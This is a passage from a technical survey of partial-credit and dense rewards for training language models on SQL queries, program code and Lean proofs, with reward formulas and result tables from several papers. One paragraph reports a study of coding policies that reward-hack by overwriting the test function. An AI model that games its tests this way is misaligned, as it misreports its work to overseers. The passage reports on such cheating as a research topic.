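Giving selection credit regardless of the result was 8.2 points worse than giving none, and the resulting policy took the most turns. Jian and colleagues conclude that it encouraged redundant exploration instead of precise selection. The difference between exact and graded credit is only about eight questions. They didn't test graded credit without the gate, which would be the densest version.

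The gated reward helps on prompts where some queries are already right, by reinforcing the explorations that found exactly the reference's columns. It can't help through partial credit on unsolved prompts, because it is zero when every query in a group fails. However, raising its weight from 0.25 to 0.375 lowered performance by ten points.

Where the selection reward was applied also mattered. Adding it to the main reward, with a single advantage for all tokens, gave 58.7 percent, below the 60.9 percent without selection credit. The paper's headline improvement of 9.9 percent over standard GRPO is measured against the 58.7 percent baseline. The improvement over GRPO on results and format alone is 5.9 percent.

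This reward still withholds selection credit from a correct query that uses different columns from the reference. *ACE-SQL* avoids this by replacing the reference's columns with a target that changes during training. One 8-billion-parameter model serves as both a retriever, which selects columns, and a generator, which writes queries with them. For each question, the retriever's target is the set of columns that the generator's correct queries use most often, with recent queries given more weight. If the generator usually finds the molecule through the table of bonds, the retriever learns to select that table. Using the reference's columns as the target instead lowered the final score by 0.6 points, and the score on BIRD's hard questions by 4.1 points.

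The retriever normally earns a reward only if its selection equals the target. Chen, Jian and colleagues also tried a dense alternative. If *C* is the selection and *U* contains every column that any recorded correct query has used, the reward is

$$r = \max_S \frac{|C \cap S|}{|S|} - 0.5\,\frac{|C \setminus U|}{|C|}$$

where *S* ranges over the column sets of those correct queries. The first term measures how much of a working set the selection covers, and the second penalizes columns that no correct query has used.

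| Retriever's reward | Retriever's score | Whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 61.5 | 63.6 |
| Dense | 62.3 | 62.1 |
| Exact set | 64.2 | 65.3 |

The retriever's score is the accuracy of a separate, fixed model that writes queries using the columns the retriever selected. Dense credit raised this score by 0.8 points, while exact-set credit raised it by 2.7. Dense credit also lowered the accuracy of the whole pipeline by 1.5 points.

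A likely reason is that the formula gives high rewards to column selections that are useless or too broad. In the molecule question, suppose that both the direct route and the reference's route have worked before. Selecting three of the reference's four columns earns 0.75, but the generator can't follow that route if the missing column is the one that joins the tables. Selecting all six columns from both routes earns 1, the same as selecting only the two that the direct query needs.

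Another possible cause of the drop in the pipeline is that the retriever dominated the updates to the parameters it shares with the generator, making the generator worse. With dense credit, the retriever's gradients were about twice as large as the generator's for much of training. Lowering the weight on the dense reward would test this.

*DualSQL*, which also uses one model to select tables and columns and to write queries, gives graded credit for the selection with no visible harm to accuracy. A selection that includes every needed column earns 0.9, even with up to five times as many columns as necessary. One with all the right tables but missing columns earns up to 0.7, and anything worse earns up to 0.5. This credit doesn't depend on whether the final query works. The 8-billion-parameter model still reached 71.1 percent on BIRD, compared with 69.6 for a version trained only to write queries.

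That conflicts with TRUST-SQL's result for ungated credit, perhaps because the systems divide the work differently. In TRUST-SQL, exploration and query writing share one rollout with a limited number of turns, so unnecessary exploration leaves fewer turns for the query. In DualSQL, they are separate rollouts, and the query writer can look up columns that the selector missed. The 1.5-point gain also includes the benefit of a selection step at test time, and *DualSQL* didn't compare graded credit with exact credit.

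### A trained model that scores clauses

*CAPER* keeps the clause structure but trains a network to judge each clause. This brings back a learned reward model, which is meant to tell harmless differences from real mistakes.

Ban and colleagues generate the training data automatically, without human labels. They take a correct query, change one part, and keep the altered version only if its result changes, so they know which clause is wrong. They also take failed queries and replace the clauses that differ from the reference query with the reference's versions. This yields more than 90,000 pairs of better and worse clauses. They then train a 9-billion-parameter model to score the better clause higher.

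The method for failed queries can mislabel clauses because it keeps a replacement if the repaired query runs, even if the result is still wrong. If a failed query has one wrong filter and an unusual but valid join, the method can also label the join as the worse clause in the data. The scorer may therefore partly learn to prefer the reference's form, as a rule would.

During reinforcement learning, clause *k* of a query with *K* clauses earns

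$$r_k = 0.5\,f_k + 0.5 \cdot \mathbf{1}[k = K] \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{right result}]$$

where f_k is the network's score. Each clause's tokens receive an advantage based on the rewards for that clause and all later ones, compared with other rollouts at the same position. Because the scorer learns only which of two clauses is better, the zero point of its scores is arbitrary. If scores tend to be positive, a query can collect more reward by having more clauses.

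Ban and colleagues trained the same 9-billion-parameter policy with three rewards. "Vote" means a majority vote over eight queries.

| Training | BIRD, single query | BIRD, vote | Spider test, single query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.6 | 61.3 | 78.7 |
| Result only | 60.2 | 62.2 | 81.6 |
| Result and matching tokens | 57.4 | 60.5 | 79.2 |
| Result and learned clause scores | 63.6 | 69.6 | 82.6 |

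With a single query, clause scores added 3.4 points on BIRD and 1.1 on Spider's test set. With voting, they added 7.4 points on BIRD. Spider's development set is a less reliable test because part of the scorer's training data came from it.

The experiment shows that learned clause scores can help, but it doesn't show that a rule couldn't do the same. Ban and colleagues didn't test a rule that compares whole clauses. The only rule-based dense reward in their comparison checks whether each token equals the reference's token at the same position, so leaving out the word DISTINCT in the molecule query would shift every later token and turn most matches into mismatches.

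Training the scorer took 37 GPU-hours, in addition to 152 for the policy, and generating its data required many more query runs. The scorer can also be used to choose among other models' queries. Given eight queries from each of four commercial models, its choices were 0.7 to 1.6 points more accurate than a majority vote. It also identified the faulty clause in 84.5 percent of failed queries. The same base model, prompted to find the mistake without this training, found it in 82.8 percent, so the training added little to its ability to locate errors.

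### Errors that a reward can't detect

An execution-only reward treats the direct query and the reference's detour as equals. This protects valid alternatives, but it also means that training has no reason to remove an unnecessary join, which can make a query slower and more likely to break when the schema changes. Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues turn this observation into a way to compare rewards. They define a reward's sensitivity to a type of error *e* as

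$$\text{RES}(R, e) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid e \text{ present}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid e \text{ absent}]\,\big|$$

If the reward's sensitivity to an error is zero, queries with the error have the same average reward, and so the same average advantage, as queries without it. Policy-gradient training then provably applies no systematic pressure against the error. The error's frequency can still change by chance or because it tends to occur together with something that does affect the reward.

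Each kind of reward misses different errors. Execution-only rewards can't detect errors that leave the result unchanged. Overlap in word sequences barely distinguishes a correct join condition from a wrong one, since the two may differ by a single word. Credit for the right tables and columns doesn't show whether the query ignored a definition supplied with the question. Comparing syntax trees detects unnecessary joins but also misses ignored definitions. In the molecule example, it would favor the unnecessary join because the reference query contains it.

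They estimated some of these sensitivities from published error counts for four systems on BIRD.

| Reward | Joins | Filters | Tables and columns | Supplied definitions | Other structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution only | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Composite | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

By these estimates, a composite reward mainly improves the detection of wrong tables and columns. The figures are rough. All four systems prompted an existing model and used no reinforcement learning. The paper also gives a formula for the execution-only estimates but not for the composite ones.

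Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues also simulated GRPO using a policy with only two parameters, an error rate for filters and one for joins. When join errors never changed the result, an execution-only reward left the join error rate at 20 percent after 2,000 steps, while the filter error rate fell to 0.4 percent. When 30 percent of join errors changed the result, the join error rate fell to 5.4 percent after 500 steps. Adding a direct penalty for each error lowered it to 2.1 percent, or 3.3 percent if the error detector often made mistakes. The simulation confirms the theorem under its own assumptions, but they didn't train a language model.

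One proposed remedy is to add checks that look for particular faults without comparing the query with the reference. For example, a check on whether a query joins more tables than it needs could penalize an unnecessary join without penalizing a more direct query for differing from the reference. The query's result carries at least half of the total weight, to keep a mistaken check from ranking a wrong query above a right one.

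*DualSQL* provides evidence from a real language model that errors persist when the reward misses them. BIRD's standard comparison ignores duplicate rows and row order. Without DISTINCT, the reference query for the molecule could list the same molecule twice and still pass. Chen, Gan and colleagues wrote a stricter comparison that counts duplicates, checks row order when the question requires one, and accepts columns in any order. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each comparison as the reward.

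| Comparison used as the reward | Accuracy, standard comparison | Accuracy, strict comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.2 | 63.7 |
| Strict | 69.6 | 66.7 |

The model trained with the standard comparison had trouble with questions that required removing duplicates or sorting, where this comparison can't detect errors. The stricter reward checked the result more carefully and gave no credit for the form of the query. It improved strict accuracy by three points without lowering the standard score.

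## Program code

A program allows more stages of checking than an SQL query does. A parser tests whether the text obeys the language's grammar. For languages such as C++ and Java, a compiler then looks for errors such as mismatched types. In Python, most of these errors appear only when the program runs. Running the program also shows whether it crashes or takes too long. Finally, unit tests run it on particular inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones.

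A checker can also compare the program's structure with that of a reference solution. A *syntax tree* represents how statements and expressions nest. A *data-flow graph* represents which variables get their values from which others.

Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the reference solution is

```
def largest(xs):
    best = xs[0]
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
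            best = x
    return best
```

There are ten tests. In six, the last number in the list is the largest, and one of these six lists has only one number. Two other lists contain only negative numbers. The table shows the results of the checks for six attempts.

| Attempt | Parses | Runs | Tests passed | Staged score | Tree similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference without the colon after "for x in xs" | no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
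| Reference with "best" misspelled in the comparison | yes | no | 0 | 0.2 | 0.98 |
| Reference with < instead of > | yes | yes | 1 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Reference starting from 0 instead of xs[0] | yes | yes | 8 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Returns the last number | yes | yes | 6 | 0.84 | about 0.4 |
| Returns max(xs) | yes | yes | 10 | 1 | about 0.4 |

The staged score comes from *SecureCodeRL* (2026). A program earns 0.2 if it parses, 0.4 if it also runs without crashing and 0.6 if it also prints something. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. The tree similarity comes from Wang, Li and Cheng (2026), in *DHRCL*, a method for training code models. If A and B are the two trees, |A| and |B| are their numbers of nodes, and TED is the number of single-node edits that turn one into the other, the similarity is

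$$\text{Sim}(A,B) = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\text{TED}(A,B)}{|A|+|B|}\right)$$

Only some of these checks locate an error. A parser can point to the missing colon, and the crash report gives the line with the misspelled variable. These locations are approximate, because a crash can result from a wrong value set many lines earlier. Unit tests evaluate the whole program, so the two failed tests for the fourth attempt don't show that the error is in its second line. Comparing trees shows where a program differs from the reference, but a difference isn't always an error, as in the last attempt.

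In item codes and tool calls, each score applies to particular tokens. In program code, the checks that locate errors mostly cover the code's form. Tests check what the program does, but they don't show which part of the code caused a failure.

### From compiling to passing tests

*Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) recounts that researchers first rewarded code for compiling, in CompCoder (2022), and then for passing tests, in CodeRL. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gave a program −1 if it didn't compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it failed any test and +1 if it passed them all. Under this rule, the third, fourth and fifth attempts all earn −0.3.

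CodeRL assigned dense credit within a program using a learned model, a second network trained to predict which of the four outcomes the program would have. The network's estimate at each token scaled that token's update. CodeRL rejected the alternative of comparing unfinished programs with the reference because textual similarity correlates poorly with whether a program works.

*Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced PPOCoder, which adds structural comparisons with a reference program to the same four levels. One term is the share of the reference's syntax subtrees that the generated program reproduces, and another is the same share for data-flow links. PPOCoder gives the sum as reward at the last token, so these terms make the reward denser without assigning it to particular parts of the program.

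In one experiment, PPOCoder completed the last 25 tokens of Python functions. There were no unit tests, so the reward depended only on whether the code compiled and how similar it was to the original. The share of completed functions that compiled rose from 52.14 to 97.68 percent, while the share that matched the original exactly hardly changed, from 42.61 to 42.63 percent. On a benchmark of problems with tests, ranging from introductory to competition level, PPOCoder solved 1.74 percent on the first attempt, compared with 1.71 percent for CodeRL. RLTF (2023), which Wang and colleagues place in the same line of work, used test feedback online, on programs the policy wrote during training.

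### Passing more tests without getting closer

A common way to give partial credit is to reward the fraction of tests passed. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared this with an all-or-nothing reward, keeping the other training settings the same. They used GRPO and RLOO, a similar method that compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

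| Model and method | One attempt, all-or-nothing | One attempt, fraction | 16 attempts, all-or-nothing | 16 attempts, fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

The fraction reward gave no reliable benefit with one attempt and did worse in every row with 16 attempts. In the first row's setting, it sped up early training, but the all-or-nothing reward caught up. The two resulting policies solved nearly the same training problems; their results matched on 97 percent of 3,521. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help, nor did switching to the all-or-nothing reward after a third of training.

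The fraction reward provided dense feedback. Among groups whose rewards weren't all equal, 77.5 percent had at least three different scores. But these scores don't measure how close a program is to being right. In the example, the attempt with < passes one test and needs one character changed, while the attempt that returns the last number passes six and needs a complete rewrite. If a group contains just these two, GRPO makes the second more likely and the first less likely.

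The number of tests passed also depends on which cases the test writer included. If nine of the ten lists had been in ascending order, a program that returns the last number would have passed at least nine tests. Another program might fail five because of a single wrong character. A program that passes nine tests can therefore be no closer to correct than one that passes five.

Li and colleagues found a real case where the fraction of tests passed was a misleading reward. The problem was to compute, for each entry in a grid, the product of all the other entries modulo 12345. One program multiplied the whole grid together and divided by each entry. It passed 84 percent of the tests, then ran out of time when the numbers became too large. Another program was closer to a working solution but received a lower reward because a logical error made it fail more tests.

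To see how common this was, they examined 392 problems on which no rollout passed every test. A language model labelled each failed program as fixable with small changes or as a dead end. Of the 318 problems with both kinds, 116 had a dead end that passed more tests than any fixable program. On 225 of the 392 problems, the update favored at least one dead end and penalized at least one fixable program. On most problems, an update barely changed the probability of a known correct solution.

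This explanation has two weaknesses. The labels count a core algorithm as a dead end if it differs from the reference's, even though it might also lead to a correct program. The probability measurement covers only one correct solution, and others may have become more likely. The benchmark results in the table don't depend on the labels or the probability measurement.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) studies a coding environment where the policy could cheat by overwriting the test function. Giving credit per test delayed cheating slightly but not significantly, and made a negligible difference to how common it became.

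### DHRCL's four rewards and three stages

Wang and colleagues keep the fraction of tests passed and add three more scores:

- The *syntax* score uses a parser that can continue past errors. It is the share of statements and blocks without an error, weighted by their length.
- The *execution* score is 1 if the program finishes without crashing or exceeding its time and memory limits, and 0 otherwise.
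- The *tree* score is the similarity to a reference solution, or 0 if the program doesn't parse. Renaming variables consistently doesn't affect it. If there are several references, the closest one counts.

Training has three stages, which weight the scores differently. The weight α changes with the policy's performance.

| Stage | Tests | Syntax | Execution | Tree | α is the batch average of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
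| Syntax | 1 | 1 | α | α | the syntax score |
| Execution | 1 | α | 1 | α | the execution score |
| Final | 1 | α | α | 1 | the fraction of tests passed |

DHRCL ends a stage when the stage's main score stops improving. It measures this score on held-out problems every two training iterations. Once it has at least 12 measurements, it runs a statistical test for an upward trend in the last eight. If two tests in a row find no upward trend, DHRCL restores the stage's best checkpoint and moves to the next stage. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the median switches came at iterations 140 and 280.

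The weights change less than the names of the stages suggest. Before training, 88 percent of the programs this model wrote for the benchmarks parsed. If the training problems were similar, α started near 0.9, and all four scores counted almost equally in the syntax stage.

DHRCL computes one advantage for the whole program and multiplies it by a weight for each token. In the syntax stage, the weight is proportional to *p*, the probability the policy gave the token. In the execution stage, all tokens have equal weight, and in the final stage, the weight is proportional to 1 − *p*. The weights always average 1. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the weights are 1.29, 1.29 and 0.43 in the syntax stage, and 0.33, 0.33 and 2.33 in the final stage.

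The aim is to reinforce established patterns first and refine uncertain choices later. But an improbable token isn't necessarily wrong, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The parser could identify the broken statement, yet DHRCL uses this information only to calculate the total reward, not to attribute the error to that statement's tokens.

### What DHRCL improved

The first three columns of numbers give the percentage of problems solved in one attempt, averaged over six benchmarks and, for the trained models, three training runs. The last column gives the percentage of groups with nearly equal rewards. AceCoder uses a learned reward model, and VeRPO accounts for the difficulty of tests.

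| Training | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Nearly equal groups, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.6 | 44.8 | 52.6 | |
| GRPO, all-or-nothing | 43.1 | 47.9 | 54.7 | 66 |
| GRPO, fraction of tests | 43.6 | 48.4 | 55.1 | 43 |
| AceCoder | 43.8 | 48.5 | 55.3 | 14 |
| VeRPO | 44.5 | 49.2 | 55.9 | 25 |
| DHRCL | 45.8 | 50.3 | 56.6 | 20 |

DHRCL had the best average at every model size, though its lead over VeRPO shrank from 1.3 points to 0.7 as the models grew. On the 8B model, it reached GRPO's final validation score in about half as many iterations. Here, rewarding the fraction of tests passed beat the all-or-nothing reward by only about half a point. Training with AceCoder's learned scores left the fewest groups without a signal, but the resulting models solved hardly more problems than those trained on the fraction of tests passed, so a denser signal alone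 didn't produce a better policy.

Much of DHRCL's improvement over all-or-nothing GRPO was in producing programs that ran to completion. It reduced the share of the 8B model's programs that failed to parse, crashed or ran out of time from 20.1 to 13.6 percent. The share of correct programs rose by only 2.4 points, while the share that ran but gave a wrong answer rose by 4.1 points. Rewards for JSON similarly improved the output's validity far more than its content.

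The next table shows results for the 8B model with one component of DHRCL changed at a time. Standard deviations across the three runs are 0.2 to 0.3 points.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Tests only | 48.4 |
| Tests and execution | 48.8 |
| Tests and syntax | 49.0 |
| Tests, syntax and execution | 49.7 |
| All four scores, no stages | 49.1 |
| All four scores, stages of fixed length | 49.6 |
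| All four scores, no token weights | 49.4 |
| All four scores, token weights in reverse order | 49.2 |
| Full DHRCL | 50.3 |

The version that uses only the test score keeps the token weights and the rule for changing stages, but it gets the same result as plain GRPO with the fraction of tests passed as the reward. The weights and the rule therefore seem to help only in combination with the other scores. The model trained on all four scores without stages solved fewer problems than the one trained on three scores with stages.

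The benefit of adapting the length of the stages is harder to explain. The fixed version switched at iterations 160 and 300, only 20 later than the adaptive version's median, but scored 0.7 points lower. A delay that small seems unlikely to explain the gap. The adaptive version may have scored higher because it restored the best checkpoint at each switch, if the fixed version didn't, or by chance, since each version had only three runs.

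### The cost of resembling a reference

The tree score penalizes correct programs that use a different method from the reference, much as comparing clauses penalizes equivalent SQL queries. In DHRCL's final stage, it has the same weight as the tests. In the example, the correct program that returns max(xs) scores 1 on the tests and about 0.4 on the tree, for a total of about 1.4. The faulty copy that starts from 0 scores 0.8 and 0.95, for a total of 1.75. The other two scores are equal because both programs parse and run, so training favors the faulty one.

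Comparing data-flow graphs has the same weakness. The reference repeatedly passes values from "x" to "best", but the program that calls max(xs) has neither variable. Using several references helps only if one of them takes the same approach as the program.

On average, this harm didn't outweigh the benefit in DHRCL's tests. Adding the tree score raised the share of problems solved from 49.7 to 50.3 percent and the average similarity to the references from 0.62 to 0.68. Wang and colleagues consider the second change the main effect. They report success only for single attempts, so their results don't show whether the policy lost alternative solutions. Results for many attempts per problem, like those Li and colleagues report, would be more informative.

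### Charging errors to their tokens

Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, use the locations that DHRCL discards. As the policy writes, a grammar checker flags each token that breaks Python's syntax. After the program is finished, a linter (a tool that looks for common mistakes and security flaws without running the code) marks further problems, and the method maps them to the tokens responsible. Unit tests don't point to any particular token, so the method spreads their result evenly over the code. The reward for token *t* is a weighted sum:

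$$R_t = w_1 g_t + w_2 l_t + w_3 d_t + \sum_i v_i u_{i,t}$$

Here *g* comes from the grammar check, *l* from the linter and *d* from a penalty for drifting from the original model. Each *u* is a task-specific reward, such as test results, data-flow similarity or feedback from a robot simulator. Each *w* and *v* is a weight.

In the example, the penalty for the missing colon would apply only where the grammar breaks, not to the correct lines around it. The attempt with < has no syntax error, so its poor test results count equally against every token, including the many correct ones.

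Spreading the test result evenly across tokens may also weaken its effect on later ones. The method trains with proximal policy optimization, in which a token's advantage normally depends on the rewards from that token onward. If a program has 100 tokens and each receives a hundredth of the test result, a mistake at token 91 can change the whole result, but only the tenth given to tokens 91 to 100 counts toward that token's advantage. PPOCoder avoids this by giving the whole result at the end.

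The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model. On MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, the share of problems it solved in one attempt rose from 0.460 to 0.653. On MBPP+, which has stricter tests, the share rose from 0.413 to 0.556. In a separate experiment with 80 robot tasks, the number of programs with Python errors fell from 77 to 11, and the number of completed tasks rose from 0 to 14. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, without this training, completed 30 tasks.

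These experiments compare the model only before and after training, so they don't isolate the effect of placing rewards on tokens. Ordinary reinforcement learning on test results could have produced much of the gain. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues state that placing rewards this way speeds up training considerably, but they report no run with the same rewards given at the end and leave such comparisons to future work.

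### Rewarding each step in the search for a bug

Finding a bug divides into steps more naturally than writing a program does, because a developer can choose a file, then a function in it, then a line. Garg, Yang-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *From Codebase to Culprit (C2C)*, train a small network for each choice. The networks rank existing files, functions and lines rather than write code.

Each network earns 1 for ranking the right candidate first, 0.8 for ranking it second, 0.6 for third and so on. The function choice counts only if the file is right, and the line choice counts only if the file and function are both right. The all-or-nothing baseline gives a reward only if all three choices are right.

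The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of scores of 1 when the right answer is ranked first, 1/2 when it is second, 1/3 when it is third, and so on. Elasticsearch is a large Java project, and SWE-bench Verified contains reported bugs from 11 Python projects.

| Choice | Elasticsearch, reward per choice | Elasticsearch, all-or-nothing | SWE-bench, reward per choice | SWE-bench, all-or-nothing |
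|---|---|---|---|---|
| File | 0.523 | 0.501 | 0.411 | 0.341 |
| Function | 0.545 | 0.522 | 0.226 | 0.212 |
| Line | 0.293 | 0.238 | 0.100 | 0.000 |

Separate rewards did better at every level, but some of the differences are too small to trust. In the main results, which average three runs, the complete system's file score on Elasticsearch is 0.501, the same as the baseline's in this comparison. The system's function score on SWE-bench is 0.282 in the main results and 0.226 in this comparison, and that gap is four times as large as the one between the two rewards.

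The line scores differ more, but on SWE-bench they count only cases where the system chose a function containing the bug, about nine of 46 in the main results. The separate rewards also give credit for ranking the right answer second or third, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of rewarding each level. The task is also easier than real debugging because Garg and colleagues add the right file to the candidates whenever their search tool misses it.

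Dividing the search into steps mattered more than dividing the reward. On Elasticsearch, the three-step search with an all-or-nothing reward scored 0.238, while a version that ranked lines directly, without first choosing a file and a function, scored 0.068.

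## What kinds of structure can supply reward

Partial credit helped in some of these formats and did nothing, or harm, in others, so having parts is not enough. The cases suggest six conditions for a structure that can supply reward:

1. A fixed rule can split the output into parts.
2. Each part has a checker or a reference answer.
3. The developer knows which parts depend on which.
4. There are few right answers, or a program can recognize equivalent ones.
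5. If every part is right, the whole is right.
6. The developer can trace each part to the tokens that produced it.

### Testing the conditions

Item codes are easy to split into parts because each code is one token, and a parser can split function calls, JSON, queries and programs. But a parser may stop at the first error, so badly broken outputs can also receive no partial credit. Reasoning text has no fixed rule for where to split it, so SAPO pairs its thinking blocks with codes by convention.

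Many parts have a checker for form but not content. A JSON validator checks only the schema, and unit tests check content only for the program as a whole.

One part of an output can match the reference by accident when it depends on another part that is wrong. For example, an item's second code can match even though its first code is wrong. A gate can withhold credit for such matches, but it has to reflect how the parts actually depend on each other. If two tools share the same arguments, a gate on the tool name withholds credit for correct arguments whenever the model picks the wrong tool.

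The next two conditions are that a program can recognize equivalent answers and that correct parts add up to a correct whole. Without the first, the reward penalizes correct answers that differ from the reference, such as the query that finds a molecule through the table of bonds. Without the second, a wrong answer can receive full reward. An item with three matching codes is always the right item, but a program can parse, run and print something without solving the problem.

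A code or field value can be traced to its tokens because its position is known, but a missing field has no tokens to penalize.

| Case | Splits by rule | Checker or reference for each part | Dependence known | Equivalent answers recognized | Right parts make a right whole | Traceable to tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item codes | yes | yes, from one recorded purchase | yes, later codes refine earlier ones | no, other items may suit the customer | yes | codes yes, reasoning no |
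| Tool calls | yes, if readable | yes | mostly, arguments belong to a tool | exact values yes, free text poorly | yes, if extra calls count as errors | yes, unless a part is missing |
| JSON extraction | yes, if it parses | yes, with a reference | partly, from the nesting | exact values yes, free text poorly | yes with a reference, no for validity alone | yes, unless a field is missing |
| SQL | yes, if it parses | only by resemblance to one reference | partly | yes, by running the query | yes for whole clauses, no for tables and columns | yes, unless a clause is missing |
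| Program code | yes, if it parses | for form only | partly | yes, as far as the tests reach | no | syntax errors and crashes roughly, failed tests no |

No case meets all six conditions, but developers can work around some of the gaps. They can run a query to recognize equivalent answers, add an outcome reward to cover what the checks on the parts miss, and include a score in the total even if it can't be traced to tokens, as in ToolRL. But if no checker exists for an output's parts, developers have to reward the outcome alone or train a judge, as CAPER's developers did for SQL clauses.

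### Where the structure comes from

The structures also differ in who or what decides where one part ends and the next begins.

A *learned code hierarchy*, such as a set of semantic IDs, comes from a quantizer trained only to approximate each item's embedding. That objective doesn't require any level to match a distinction customers care about. If price accounted for much of the variation in the embeddings, the first code could separate cheap products from expensive ones, and SAPO would treat a cheap lamp as a better substitute for a cheap funnel than an expensive funnel would be. Items that share more initial codes have more similar embeddings, but because the codes are built from embeddings, this doesn't show that customers would accept one item in place of the other.

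Research on hierarchical reinforcement learning, which breaks long tasks into subtasks, has the same difficulty. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025) reviews this field and concludes that it is still unclear what makes a structure good. Subtasks defined by an expert can make learning much easier, but subtasks that fit the problem poorly can slow learning or lead to a worse policy. For example, a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors learns faster until it meets a stuck door that needs an unusual push.

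A *declared schema* is more trustworthy in this respect because people write it for a program that will use the fields. A weather service, for example, needs the city and the date, so a call that gets one of them right is partly right in a meaningful sense.

In SQL and program code, the structure comes from a *formal grammar and execution*. The grammar divides the text into clauses or statements, and execution shows whether the whole query or program works.

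The remaining kind of structure is a *sequence of states checked by an environment*, and proof assistants are the purest example. The environment responds to each step, so it can judge part of a solution without a reference solution.

### Proof assistants: valid steps that lead nowhere

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A theorem starts as an open goal. The prover writes commands called *tactics*, each of which closes a goal or turns it into new ones, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. If a tactic doesn't apply, Lean reports an error. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, used Lean as the training environment for Google DeepMind's AlphaProof.

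Lean meets most of the conditions. It splits a proof into tactics, checks each one, locates errors and accepts any correct proof, however unusual. But a proof can consist entirely of valid tactics and still be unfinished.

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, turned Lean's verdicts into a reward. Their policy writes a whole proof at once, and tactic *k* earns

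$$r_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the proof is complete} \\ -0.05 & \text{if the proof fails and tactic } k \text{ comes before the first error} \\ -0.1 & \text{if the proof fails and tactic } k \text{ is at or after the first error} \end{cases}$$

Later tactics count as wrong because they build on an invalid state. The method subtracts the group's success rate from this reward and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only at the first token of each tactic. That token usually names the tactic and so determines the direction of the proof.

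If one of four proofs succeeds, the first token of each of its tactics gets +2.48. In the failed proofs, the first token of a tactic gets −0.88 before the error and −0.93 from the error onward. If all four fail, the values are −0.05 and −0.10, so a group that gave no signal under an outcome reward now gives a small, entirely negative one. A valid step in a failed proof is penalized less than an invalid one but never reinforced. Proofs that take longer than 15 seconds to check earn 0 for every tactic, so in a group without successes they score higher than proofs that Lean could check in time.

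Kim and Yun trained two 7-billion-parameter provers on 10,000 examples. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in at least one of 64 attempts. MiniF2F has 244 test problems, mostly from competitions, and ProofNet has 186 at undergraduate level.

| Training | STP-Lean, MiniF2F | STP-Lean, ProofNet | DeepSeek-Prover, MiniF2F | DeepSeek-Prover, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 56.7 | 19.1 | 57.2 | 17.7 |
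| Outcome only | 57.9 | 19.0 | 57.4 | 17.6 |
| Tactics only | 56.8 | 17.9 | 57.8 | 17.6 |
| Outcome and tactics | 59.2 | 19.0 | 57.8 | 18.5 |

The combination was never worse than the outcome reward alone, but its largest advantage, 1.3 points, amounts to about three problems. The standard deviations are mostly between 0.3 and 1 point.

Lean's checks of individual tactics may not explain even that gain. In another run on STP-Lean, Kim and Yun gave every tactic in a failed proof the same penalty of −0.1, so Lean only had to split the proof into tactics and check whether it was complete. This version scored 58.7 percent on MiniF2F, close to the full method's 59.2. With 32 attempts per problem, it scored 57.7 percent and the full method 57.1. On ProofNet, distinguishing valid tactics from invalid ones added about one point, or two problems.

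The placement of the advantage made at least as much difference. The MiniF2F score was 57.8 when Kim and Yun spread the tactic's advantage over all its tokens, about the same as with the outcome reward alone, and 57.5 when they put it on the last token.

Lean's verdict doesn't measure progress toward a proof, as one of the trained policy's failed attempts shows. The problem, from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, asks for all functions on the integers that satisfy a certain equation. The policy substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the equation, simplified the results and called a tactic for linear integer arithmetic, which failed because it can't reason about an unknown function. The earlier steps had brought the solution no closer, but because they were all valid, they earn the same reward as the opening of a promising proof.

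A natural remedy is to reward progress as well as validity. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) describes an attempt to do this by counting open goals before and after each tactic:

$$R = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\text{goals after}}{\text{goals before}}\right)$$

With this term, the prover solved 67.2 percent of MiniF2F problems within 32 attempts, compared with 68.4 percent for a plain success-or-failure reward. The difference is only three problems, but there was no sign of a benefit. The number of goals is a poor measure of progress, because splitting a hard goal into two easy ones raises the count and so earns nothing. In a three-step proof in the paper, the first two steps earn nothing and the last earns 1, although it relies on both. The bonus also applied only to successful proofs, so it couldn't help with theorems the policy never proved.

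### Knowledge graphs: matching the path to an answer

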